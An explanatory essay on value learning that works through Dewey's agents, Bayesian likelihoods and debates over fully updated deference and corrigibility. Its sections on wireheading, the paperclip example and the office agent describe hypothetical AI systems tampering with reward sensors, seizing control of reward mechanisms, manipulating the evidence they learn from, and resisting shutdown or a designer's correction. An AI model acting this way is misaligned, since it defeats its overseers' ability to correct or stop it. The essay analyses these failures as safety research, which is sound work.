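# The likelihood in value learning: does it solve the problem of specifying a utility function or only move it?

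## How an agent can be built to learn its goal from evidence

In value learning, designers give an artificial agent a set of possible goals, rather than a single stated goal, and a method for working out from evidence which one is right. The evidence can include what people say, the choices they make, or the labels they attach to examples. The approach responds to the specification problem, the problem of formally stating the goal that the designers intend. This is easy for chess, because the rules define winning, but nobody has a formal statement of a goal such as making people happy.

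Any such method needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence if a given goal is the right one. The designers have to write this rule themselves. Some researchers think this replaces the hopeless task of specifying a utility function with a manageable one, while others think it is the same task in a less familiar form. The dispute involves little formal mathematics, most of it from a six-page conference paper published in 2011.

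### Agents, histories and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. For example, a chess program moves a piece and then observes the opponent's reply. The agent's history is the full record of its actions and observations up to a given time. In many designs, each observation comes with a number called the reward, which the designers use to signal approval.

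A utility function gives each outcome, or each whole history, a number that measures how good it is by the agent's goal. An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it compares them by expected utility: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have expected utility 0.6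 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. A designer who writes a utility function therefore has to get the sizes of the gaps between outcomes right as well as their ranking.

The idealized agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI maximizes expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate.

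### The reward maximizer

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered what would happen if somebody built an approximation of AIXI. His paper appeared in the conference volume of Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), *Artificial General Intelligence*. In it he defines an agent, finds a fault, repairs it, and then does the same again. The agent he begins with picks its action at step *k* by this rule:

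$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

Here *h* is a complete history, from the start to some last step *m*, and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the rewards in it. The history before step *k* is $h_{<k}$. $P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$ is the probability that the complete history will be *h*, given $h_{<k}$ and that the agent now does *a*. The sum runs over all complete histories, and "arg max" picks the action that makes the sum largest. (Dewey writes *y* for an action and *x* for what the agent receives in return.) The rule again maximizes expected utility, with total reward as the utility.

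Dewey's agent differs from AIXI in one detail, how it treats its own future actions. AIXI's calculation assumes that the agent will keep maximizing reward at every later step. In the real world, events may interfere with a machine's later decisions, so Dewey's agent predicts its own future actions in the same way as it predicts everything else.

Dewey argues that the final goal of an agent trained by reward is the reward itself, not whatever goal its trainers reward, and that it serves human purposes only as long as serving them is the best way to get reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent will try to win, but a sufficiently capable one will find that it can alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward, which researchers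 call wireheading.

Putting obstacles between an agent and its reward does little to stop it from cheating. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a setup in which programmers press a button whenever they like what the agent does, and then a stronger design in which the button sits inside the agent as a black box, perhaps with its own intelligence and the power to punish interference. An agent that understands the arrangement still gains by taking control of the box. For Dewey this makes intelligence a liability, because each improvement makes the agent more useful but also better at getting round its restrictions. An agent that cheated successfully would go on acquiring energy, space, time and freedom from interference, so that nobody could ever stop the flow of reward.

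### The observation-utility maximizer

Dewey's repair takes the rewards out and puts a utility function *U* in their place, one that scores the whole history:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\; P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

Everything else stays the same, but the agent behaves very differently because it now uses *U* to compare plans instead of waiting to receive it as a signal. If a plan would replace *U* with a function that is easier to satisfy, the agent scores that plan with its current *U*, and a future in which a different function steers the agent probably scores poorly. For the same reason, the agent will not falsify its memories to fool its later self. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reward maximizer works against each safeguard its designers try, and that this change makes the problem vanish.

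Tampering with sensors is a subtler case, because a false but favourable reading does enter the history. Dewey answers that evidence of the tampering enters the history as well, and that a properly designed *U* will discount readings from such sensors. By his account, a properly designed *U* must use everything in the history to work out how probable various real-world outcomes are, allowing for unreliable sensors and inferring distant events from local observations. It must also distinguish any two outcomes that differ in value to humans, and give each a number proportionate to its value. The designer therefore has to write the protection against tampering into *U*, along with the rest of the goal.

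A designer can write a utility function *U* for chess by giving 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones. Writing one for vague, high-level purposes may be very difficult. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent evaluates *U* on its own internal representation of the world, and if that representation is a neural network, the designers may not understand it well enough to define *U* on it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, which covers only agents that maximize an external reward signal, to utility functions over histories. As far as Wyeth and Hutter know, they are the first to do so rigorously for a general class of such functions. Some of the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after finitely many steps. One can treat this as the agent's death, in which case *U* needs a value for histories that end early,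 or as ignorance about what comes next, which requires a different way of taking expectations. The choice affects what the agent does, so it is another decision that someone has to make.

### The value learner

The reward maximizer had one real attraction, which is that nobody had to write down its goal beforehand. Dewey's last agent is an attempt to get this back without the fault. The designers give it a pool of candidate utility functions, and a probability distribution over the pool that depends on the history. The rule of choice becomes

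$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} U(h)\; P_2(U \mid h)$$

$P_1$ is the *P* of the earlier formulas under a new label. The inner sum averages the score $U(h)$ that each candidate *U* gives to the history *h*, weighted by $P_2(U \mid h)$, the probability that *U* is the right candidate if the history turns out to be *h*. This average utility replaces the single $U(h)$ in the observation-utility maximizer's formula.

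It matters that $P_2$ depends on the complete history and not just on the history so far. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on Dewey's agent, has the example of a drone that must bring a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The drone gives the two possibilities equal probability and can find out, at a small cost, which is true. Suppose that delivery to the right place is worth 1, delivery to the wrong place 0, and that finding out costs 0.1. If the drone weighed every future by its present probabilities, a delivery to either address would score 0.5, and finding out first would only bring the score down to 0.4. If it weighs each future by the probabilities it will have once that future has come about, finding out first scores 0.9. The agent thus has a reason to learn its goal before acting on it. (The essay also notes that the inner sum is itself just a utility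 function, which is the root of the complaint that a value learner is a fixed-goal agent in disguise.)

Dewey holds that the agent cannot deliberately seek out evidence that its goal is an easy one, provided that its probabilities obey the ordinary axioms. The probability it now gives a candidate goal equals the average of the probabilities it may give that goal later, each weighted by its chance of coming about, so it cannot expect any action to raise or lower that probability. Everitt and Hutter give the example that deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should.

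### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Dewey writes $P_2(U \mid h)$ in one piece. It is a posterior, meaning the probabilities of the candidates after the evidence is in, and his abstract asks the designers only for "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising probabilities, divides the posterior into parts:

$$P(U \mid h) = \frac{P(U)\; P(h \mid U)}{\sum_{U'} P(U')\; P(h \mid U')}$$

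$P(U)$ is the prior, the probability the agent assigns to candidate *U* before seeing any evidence. $P(h \mid U)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence in *h* if *U* is the right candidate. The agent's own actions are also in *h*, but the likelihood takes them as given and covers only what the agent observes in response. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every candidate *U′* in the pool, so that the posteriors sum to one. For any two candidates, the denominators cancel, so the odds between them after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

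A utility function that the designers left out of the pool has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. With a good pool and a reasonable prior, the likelihood lets the agent infer what people want from what they do. According to Everitt and Hutter, the designer of an observation-utility maximizer must supply a utility function, the designer of a reward maximizer need not, and the designer of a value learner must supply the posterior over utility functions given an observation. Dewey does not claim to have supplied this posterior. He calls the design of the probability distributions and of the pool "crucial and non-trivial", and says that his framework is not a full design for a safe agent.

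Everitt and Hutter show that a seemingly natural choice of likelihood can make a value learner act like a reward maximizer. Their agent takes rewards as its evidence. If it sees reward *r* in a state *s* of the world, the likelihood is 1 for every candidate utility function that assigns *s* the utility *r* and 0 for every other. After that reward, only the candidates that assign *s* the utility *r* remain, so the expected utility of any state equals whatever the reward sensor reports there. The agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximizer would and has the same motive to tamper with the sensor. This happens because the agent allows for tampering when it forecasts its rewards but not when it interprets them. The probabilities that guide its actions are inconsistent with those that revise its goal, which violates Dewey's proviso. Everitt and Hutter propose permitting only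 actions after which the two sets of probabilities agree about future rewards, and they prove that this removes the motive to tamper. They leave open how to construct a prior that meets this condition robustly.

### Seventy cups of tea

In the wireheading case, the likelihood went wrong because the agent could corrupt its own evidence. A likelihood can decide the outcome just as completely when the evidence is uncorrupted and everybody agrees on it. Suppose an agent must choose which drink to order for one person in an office. It has a record of 100 mornings, on which the person picked tea 70 times and coffee 30 times. Tea is the default and arrives unless the person asks for coffee. The pool holds two candidate utility functions. Under "wants tea", serving tea is worth 1 and serving coffee 0; under "wants coffee", these values are reversed. The two candidates are equally probable at first,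 so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each morning's pick depends only on what the person wants and not on the other picks, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the likelihoods of the single picks.

The designer must still specify how likely a person is to pick tea under each candidate goal. One designer writes rule A, under which people pick the drink they want 80% of the time. Another designer considers that people get tea if they do nothing, and writes rule B. Under rule B, a person who wants tea picks it 95% of the time, and a person who wants coffee still ends up with tea 70% of the time.

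| If the person... | Rule A: picks tea | Rule A: picks coffee | Rule B: picks tea | Rule B: picks coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants tea | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| wants coffee | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under rule A the odds of "wants tea" against "wants coffee" are

$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.20}\right)^{70} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.80}\right)^{30} = 4^{70} \times 4^{-30} = 4^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

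or about 10²⁴ to 1 for tea. Under rule B they are

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{70} \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.30}\right)^{30} \approx (1.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{-24}) \approx 8.7 \times 10^{-15}$$

which is about 10¹⁴ to 1 for coffee. The agent with rule A orders tea and the agent with rule B orders coffee, each with an expected utility that is 1 for all practical purposes.

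The conclusion reverses because the two rules weigh each pick differently. Under rule A, each tea multiplies the odds for tea by 4 and each coffee divides them by 4, so only the surplus of 40 teas counts. Under rule B, each tea multiplies the odds by only 1.36, since almost everybody ends up with tea, while each coffee divides them by 6, since someone who wanted tea would be unlikely to go out of their way to ask for coffee. The 30 coffees easily outweigh the 70 teas. The person would have had to pick tea at least 86 times in 100 for rule B to favour tea.

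The prior could not have made up the difference. If the agent with rule A had started at a thousand to one in favour of coffee, it would still have finished at about 10²¹ to 1 for tea. Both agents had the same record and the same pool, which contained the right answer, whichever that is.

Rule A is a reasonable first guess about people who mostly get what they want and sometimes slip, and rule B is one about people who put up with defaults. But to write the 0.70 in rule B, a designer must already have a view on how readily someone who wants coffee will drink tea to save trouble. This is much the same kind of view about the person's wants and habits that the agent was supposed to form. Someone has to take such a view before the agent reads its first record. Even in assistance games, where the likelihood follows from a model of the person, someone has to assume the model. It remains unclear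 who is in a position to choose between the two rules, and whether the choice requires less of them than writing down "this person wants coffee" would have.

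## The case that the problem has only been moved

Given a record that both designers accept, the choice between rule A and rule B decides which drink the agent orders. Some researchers conclude that the designer of a value learner still writes the goal, but in a notation that makes it hard to recognize. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, summarizes the complaint as "we've kicked the can up a meta-level". Designers wanted to avoid having to hard-code a person's preferences correctly the first time, but now they must do the same with the rules for working out those preferences. The complaint can be stated exactly in a few lines of algebra.

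### The value learner as a fixed-goal agent

The inner sum in Dewey's rule for the value learner runs over all the candidate utility functions, so its result depends on the history *h* and on nothing else. Call that result *W(h)*, and use Bayes' rule to write out the posterior inside it:

$$W(h) = \sum_{U} U(h)\; P_2(U \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{U} U(h)\; P(U)\; P(h \mid U)}{\sum_{U'} P(U')\; P(h \mid U')}$$

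Putting *W* back into the rule of choice gives

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} W(h)\; P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

This is the observation-utility maximizer's rule with *W* in place of *U*. The value learner therefore ranks actions exactly as an agent with the single utility function *W* would in every situation. The formula for *W* contains the pool of candidates, the prior and the likelihood, all of which the designers supply before the agent acts. Evidence never changes *W*. It only narrows down which history the agent is in, and *W* assigned a score to every history from the start.

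For the office agent, let a history consist of 100 recorded mornings followed by one drink that the agent serves. *W* is then the posterior probability of "wants tea" if the history ends in tea, and one minus that probability if it ends in coffee.

| Mornings with tea, out of 100 | *W* of serving tea under rule A | *W* of serving tea under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 51 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
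| 70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rule A amounts to "serve whichever drink the person picked more often", and rule B to "serve coffee unless the person picked tea at least 86 times". Either designer could have typed that instruction directly, without mentioning wants or probabilities, and the agent would have served the same drinks. The designer who chose 0.95 and 0.70 also set the threshold of 86, very likely without noticing. Everitt and Hutter's learner that acted like a reward maximizer is a worse case, because its *W* was the reading on the reward sensor, a goal its designers never meant to write.

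*W* also has to score the histories that the agent itself brings about. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when an agent that learns its values has a motive to influence which values it learns, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. A child who thinks that taking a cookie is fine until her mother forbids it does best by not asking. The office agent could hide the coffee for 100 mornings. The person would pick tea every time, and under rule A, which was written without hidden coffee in mind, this would be overwhelming evidence for tea. *Reward function learning*, an online introduction to the subject, starts from this difference between a learning process that the agent can influence and one that it cannot, such as looking up the right answer on a read-only list. Dewey's condition that the probabilities obey the ordinary axioms rules out the trick,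 but somebody still has to write a likelihood that meets the condition and gives sensible probabilities for what people pick after the agent has hidden the coffee.

### How much the identity proves

The identity holds for anything that learns. An engineer who writes the training program for a spam filter determines which filter each possible collection of labelled messages will produce. In that sense she has written the filter, although she could not have written it by hand and may not know what is in it. Similarly, a company could install Rule A in a thousand offices, and it would order a different set of drinks in each, for people its author had never met. To state the goal directly, the author would have had to find out what each of them likes.

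So the identity shows that the two problems have the same form, since each requires a function from histories to numbers, but not that they are equally hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has done much to develop the case against value learning as a complete solution, concedes the point in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He thinks that a rule able to learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, meaning that its shortest description is shorter. He adds that this does not mean anybody knows such a rule.

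The identity implies that designers are no better off only if we add further premises about the rule. Yudkowsky and others supply one, that an agent with a faulty rule will not let people repair it. Another is that nobody knows how to write a sound rule.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Many people find it intuitive that an agent unsure of its goal will be modest, since it knows that it may be wrong and should therefore listen. Yudkowsky and his co-authors examined how far this goes on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. They call the whole apparatus that assigns different utility functions to different possible worlds a "meta-utility function". Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, which gives the agent a reason to study political history.

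The uncertainty only works as uncertainty if some observation could reduce it. Suppose that the right utility function is $U_1$ if a fair coin in a sealed box came up heads and $U_2$ if it came up tails, and that explosives have since destroyed the coin. An agent that expects never to find out will act from then on as if it had the one utility function

$$0.5 \cdot U_1 + 0.5 \cdot U_2$$

In the office example, suppose that a third drink, hot chocolate, is worth 0.6 under both candidate utility functions, and that the agent learns nothing from the record of picks. Tea and coffee each have expected utility 0.5, so the agent will serve chocolate every morning from then on. Although it is uncertain what the person wants, it behaves exactly like an agent with a fixed utility function that ranks chocolate highest.

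michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, drew the lesson that the intuition about modesty is really about learning. What makes an agent hold back is the information it expects to gain, which one can measure by how badly it expects its present probabilities to approximate the ones it will have some number of steps later. When that quantity reaches zero, so does the caution, however uncertain the agent remains. michaelcohen also believed that it falls to zero fairly quickly as the agent goes on acting. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who compiled a series of posts on value learning, objected that the theorem cited for this concerns only the limit and gives no rate. He agreed that uncertainty about the utility function makes a difference only while there is information still to gain.

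Such an agent ends up at its ideal target, which Yudkowsky's *Ideal target* (2017) defines as the value that the utility function takes in the actual world, or its expected value after the agent has updated on all the evidence it could possibly get. The two definitions agree about the colour of the sky, which anybody can check, but not about the coin in the box. If chocolate is worth €8 in worlds where the sky is blue and €5 elsewhere, then in the ideal target it is worth €8. Somebody chose the likelihood, which here makes the worth of chocolate depend on the colour of the sky. The agent can learn everything about the sky without finding a reason to doubt this connection, because it uses the connection to tell which observations are reasons.

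### Fully updated deference

An agent is corrigible if it lets people stop it or change it. The hope that uncertainty would make agents corrigible is mainly associated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off-switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, so the agent now considers red paperclips and yellow staples about equally likely.

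Suppose two equally probable goals remain, and each is worthless by the standard of the other. If the agent pursues one, its expected score is 0.5, and if it achieves half of each, it gets 0.5 for certain. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they want, and the agent expects them to reach, say, 0.6 by the correct standard. So it prefers to be switched off. The advantage of deferring grows with the number of possible goals. With a thousand equally probable and incompatible goals, guessing yields an expected score of 0.001, and the agent will defer if it expects people to do even slightly better than that.

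MIRI objects that the agent can also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two goals is correct, and then pursue that one. If finding out lowers its score by 0.1, it scores 0.9, which beats deferring. In Astral Codex Ten's dramatized version, the agent asks people for their favourite colour, hears "red", and then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned what it can from people, it has no remaining reason to defer to them, and it can foresee this.

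It is hard to build an agent that defers to people but believes it cannot learn anything more from them. The agent defers because it expects people to do well by the correct candidate utility function. If their behavior depends on which candidate is correct, the agent can learn which it is by watching them. If their behavior does not depend on this, the agent has no particular reason to leave decisions to them.

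Another reply is that people who switch the agent off could then use a better AI system, perhaps a repaired version of the same one, and the agent should count this when it works out the value of deferring. That could raise the value from 0.6 to above 0.9. This reply helps if one of the agent's candidates is what people really want. But the paperclip agent can foresee that a repaired successor would make hardly any paperclips, and none of its candidates scores that future well.

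The likelihood determines which goal the agent learns, and the agent will resist interference just as firmly whether that goal is right or wrong. Yudkowsky writes of a faulty learning rule of this kind that "its metaness doesn't help at all on corrigibility".

For example, after 70 teas the office agent with rule B is almost certain that the person wants coffee. Its designer now decides that rule B was a mistake and comes to install rule A, under which the agent would serve tea. The agent evaluates this plan with its current *W*, just as an observation-utility maximizer uses its current *U* to evaluate any plan to replace that *U*. The current *W* assigns almost no value to a future in which the agent serves tea. The designer's protests do not help, because rule B covers only morning drinks and does not specify how probable a protest is under each candidate. A designer with more foresight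 could have written a likelihood for protests, but the agent would then respond to protests as that likelihood prescribed, whether or not the designer had got it right.

The agent can start to resist before it has finished learning. It cannot expect its probabilities to shift in a known direction, so an agent that foresees that all the evidence would convince it that the goal is coffee already believes that it is. If the learned goal is only slightly off, there may be no conflict, because the best outcome by the agent's goal is then close to the best by the human one, and the agent would lose more by fighting than it stood to gain. Astral Codex Ten argues, however, that the agent has the same reasons to resist even if its goal is off by 1% or 0.1%.

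### Vendrov's reply and Christiano's answer

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ivan Vendrov denies that any of this counts strongly against utility uncertainty. In MIRI's worked example, the agent considers three utility functions, and people's true utility function is not among them. Every advocate of the approach agrees that the true function needs a prior above zero. Vendrov thinks such a prior is easy to describe, for instance one that spreads probability over all computer programs, but that building an agent that reasons with it may be intractable. He treats this as a separate difficulty and assumes instead that the true function is one of the three.

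The agent still refuses to let people switch it off, because it expects to do better than they would whichever of the three is correct. Vendrov argues that if the agent is right, shutting it down would be bad by people's own true utility function. If it is wrong, a highly capable agent has false beliefs. A bug could cause that, but a bug could ruin almost any approach to safety. He worries more that developers under competitive pressure may choose systems that get things done over systems with accurate beliefs. He concludes that fully updated deference reduces to two other problems, a bad prior and the competitive disadvantage of keeping an agent's beliefs well calibrated.

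Shah reached a similar conclusion. He did not find the deference argument very compelling. He thought that if the agent had a good distribution over utility functions and interpreted its evidence correctly, it would be fine for it to maximize expected utility, even though it would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would stop people from switching it off.

Vendrov's argument leaves out the likelihood. A non-zero prior on the true function does not ensure that the agent will come to believe in it. Both office agents had the true function in their pool, yet one of them became almost certain of the wrong one. One could call that a false belief, as Vendrov's dilemma requires, but the agent would not correct it by getting better at finding things out, and more mornings would only have made the agent surer.

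Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Vendrov by asking what people had wanted from uncertainty. Many who work on giving AI systems the right objective think it is very hard to write a learning procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Corrigibility attracts them because it might make such a procedure unnecessary. They have mostly resigned themselves to a bad prior, or to evidence that cannot settle what people value, so an argument that starts by setting these problems aside does not help them. Christiano takes the deference argument to show that uncertainty about utility does not remove the need for a procedure that is right in the limit.

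Christiano allowed that someone might be optimistic because they think the limit is far away, or because they expect to solve the remaining difficulties of value learning directly. He understood from a discussion that Russell held something like the first view. On this view, the problem may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best guess about human values at each stage is good enough to act on. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems did most of the cognitive science.

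Another participant in the discussion raised a question that follows directly from the identity. If somebody had a prior from which a machine could learn human preferences, why put it inside a superintelligent agent? One could do the learning first and examine the result before any agent acted on it, which would also keep the agent from making mistakes while it was still learning. Uncertainty inside the acting agent does not supply the learning procedure, and someone who already had the procedure might have little need for the uncertainty.

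### Goal inference with unlimited data

In an earlier post, which Shah included in his series, Christiano considers whether anyone can write a procedure that is right in the limit. He discusses systems that watch what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better by those preferences. He likes this approach, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now. To isolate the difficulty, he assumes that the machine has unlimited computation and, instead of limited data, the person's complete policy, a table that lists what they would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it remains wide open.

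Modelling a person's mistakes is hard because the agent is meant to choose better than the person does, and predicting the person's choices is not enough for that. Suppose an office worker picks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest. A system that predicts these choices perfectly and orders accordingly will reproduce them, mistakes included. As Christiano puts it, "A perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To order better than the worker would, the agent has to know which picks were mistakes. Perhaps the worker wants tea and the coffees were slips, or perhaps the worker wants coffee and picked tea out of laziness. The model of mistakes determines which parts of the worker's behaviour the agent discards and which it keeps, so Christiano treats it as central.

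The usual way of improving a model, preferring whatever predicts better, cannot identify the right likelihood. Suppose workers choose between tea and coffee each morning. Under rule C, people pick the drink they want 70% of the time, and under rule B they pick it 30% of the time. A worker who wants tea under rule C and a worker who wants coffee under rule B both pick tea on 70% of mornings. The two descriptions give every pick the same probability, so no record of picks, however long, can favour either. A theorem about planners and rewards extends this to all behaviour. That includes what the worker says when asked, and the agent needs a rule for interpreting those answers too, because they can be polite, careless or wrong.

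According to Christiano, the error models in use are very simple. Some add random noise to observations of an expert's actions, and others, like rules A and C, assume that the expert chooses at random with a bias towards better actions. Human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he sees no guarantee that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of the person would do. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI system to pursue for them. Enough progress in cognitive science might settle the matter, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

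The boldest claim in Christiano's post is that writing down a model of human imperfections is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. If that is right, value learning at full scale is not worth the effort. But he offers the claim as his opinion, and the arguments around it support only the weaker claims that predictive accuracy will not identify the right model and that the simple models are false. He also accepts that in narrow domains people behave approximately rationally and a simple error model is approximately right, so the method can work for driving from one place to another. He doubts that it can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

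### A wrong-way reduction

Vendrov defended utility uncertainty only against the deference argument. At the end of his post, he agrees with Shah that utility uncertainty smuggles in all the complexity of alignment. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Shah had traced that complexity to two tasks that seem hard, creating a distribution over utility functions that is sure to include the true one and correctly interpreting observations as evidence about those functions. He wrote that the likelihood "is arbitrary and not a fact about the world", and that there is therefore no way to ensure that one has it right.

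Vendrov could not tell whether moving the difficulty into the likelihood was conceptual progress or a "wrong-way reduction", which turns a hard problem into an impossible one. In the theory of computing, reducing problem X to problem Y means showing that anyone who could solve Y could solve X. This is useful when Y is easier. Anyone with a table of the best move in every chess position could play perfect chess, but knowing this doesn't help a beginner, because nobody can produce the table. If nobody can produce a correct likelihood either, then the proof that a value learner with one would act well is correct but useless.

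Shah's "not a fact about the world" applies even to how often people who want coffee settle for tea, which looks measurable. A designer who doubted the 0.70 in rule B could run a survey, but she would first have to sort people by what they want. If she sorted them by what they say, she would be assuming, without measuring it, that people report their wants correctly, and that assumption is a likelihood for statements. More elaborate schemes have the same problem. One would have people first describe how they want their lives to go, for example with time to think and talk in a safe environment, and would then learn their values only from lives that went that way. Shah commented that this too contains a model of mistakes, in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most such models and possibly good enough,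 but still an assumption that the designers hard-code and may get wrong. The proposer replied that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

michaelcohen accepted that the likelihood is arbitrary in Shah's sense and was not convinced that this made the task prohibitively hard. The designers would have to choose one that the agent cannot game. They would also have to make sure that by the time the agent has more or less stopped learning it has a pretty good grasp of the true utility function, which might come down to whether the evidence is enough to identify the best course of action. Shah thought that even this asked for too much, since it does not matter much if a household robot never works out the optimal schedule for cleaning the house, as long as it cleans somewhat regularly. A likelihood that is roughly right may well do for the robot, and cleaning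 is the kind of narrow task for which Christiano too expects simple models of human error to serve. Nobody in these exchanges offers a likelihood for designing a city, or a way to tell whether a proposed one was roughly right.

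## The case that the new problem is easier

The likelihood may be easier to write than the goal, although nobody has written either one for designing a city. Some researchers expect the likelihood to be much shorter, because a rule for finding out what people value doesn't have to contain those values. Others hope that a flawed specification does less damage when the agent treats it as evidence about the goal than when it treats it as the goal itself.

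### A short rule for a long goal

The relevant length is that of the shortest computer program that does the job, which mathematicians call algorithmic complexity. A program for looking up words in a dictionary is far shorter than the dictionary, because the dictionary already exists and the program only has to read it. The same program works just as well on a dictionary ten times as thick.

Likelihoods can work the same way. Suppose the office agent serves a thousand people, each with their own ranking of ten drinks. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten drinks, so a designer who wrote the rankings out would need about 22 binary digits per person and some 22,000 for the office. A rule that people mostly pick the drink they rank highest takes up the same few lines for one person as for a thousand. The rankings reach the agent through the record of picks. If *R* is a program that computes the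 goal *U* from data *D* about people, then

$$K(U \mid D) \le |R|$$

where $|R|$ is the length of *R*, and $K(U \mid D)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs *U* when it has *D* to read. A designer who writes the goal directly has to produce *U* without *D*, which can take far more.

Critics of value learning accept this, as Yudkowsky does. Arbital describes a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what humans value. A superintelligent agent would be good at finding out the physical facts, so such a function would probably solve the whole problem. Arbital also calls it plausible that a short one exists, but adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal had been "immediately shot down". It names one informal proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for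 longer. It calls it doubtful that anybody could write this as a simple function of what an agent observes.

A short program can also be hard to find. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 binary digits, so a search for a rule of that length is hopeless unless something distinguishes good rules from bad ones. Somebody who misread a dictionary would soon notice, because the definitions would make no sense. In an online discussion with Christiano about act-based systems, which choose each step by what their user would approve of, and goal-directed systems, which pursue a long-term goal, one participant objected that a wrong procedure for extracting values gives its designers no feedback. They would therefore more or less have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt. Designers who only want to predict people's short-term behavior can check their predictions.

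### Will "human values" get a definition?

Another participant, who was working on a theory of agents as parts of the physical world, was more hopeful. Replying to the participant who feared having to solve cognitive science at the first attempt, this participant imagined that people discover an intelligent alien species that has its own values and errors of judgement and cooperates fully. After enough generations of study, people would probably understand what the aliens value. They could then study a second species and a third, and by that stage the work would look much like discovering physical laws. That was also a vague, intuitive process until Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, gave it a mathematical model. The participant expected "human values" to get a rigorous definition in the same way. If designers could then state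 formally what would count as success in the study of values, they could make it part of the agent's goal and leave the research to the agent.

Christiano then joined the exchange and found the comparison with Solomonoff induction strange, because he had already assumed powerful inference and wanted to know what problem to apply it to. As an example, he asked what the procedure would return for a committee. The other participant answered that it would return roughly a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, because a committee behaves as if it were maximizing such a sum when it reaches an efficient compromise, one that can't be improved for one member without making it worse for another. Christiano replied that hardly any real committee has reached such a compromise, and that the answer avoided the difficulty by assuming one.

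The other participant then proposed treating irrationality as the result of limited computing power and a peculiar prior. In their example, a sick person starts out 90% sure that homeopathy works and has seen a controlled trial that went against it. With no time to think, the person takes the homeopathic pill. With time to think, they may realize that the trial shows which medicine works, and take the conventional one. Even if hurried choices are much more common, the procedure gives most weight to choices made after long thought, so it infers that the person wants whichever pill works. This attractive result depends on fitting a goal and a prior to the same behaviour at once. The participant agreed that this risks overfitting and had no "impeccable argument" that the right formalism would avoid it.

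### Pointing at a person and at a mistake

The rule this participant had in mind fits in one English sentence: find the utility function for which it is most reasonable to call this person an intelligent agent pursuing it. A program needs a formal definition of every term in that sentence, and those definitions add to the program's length.

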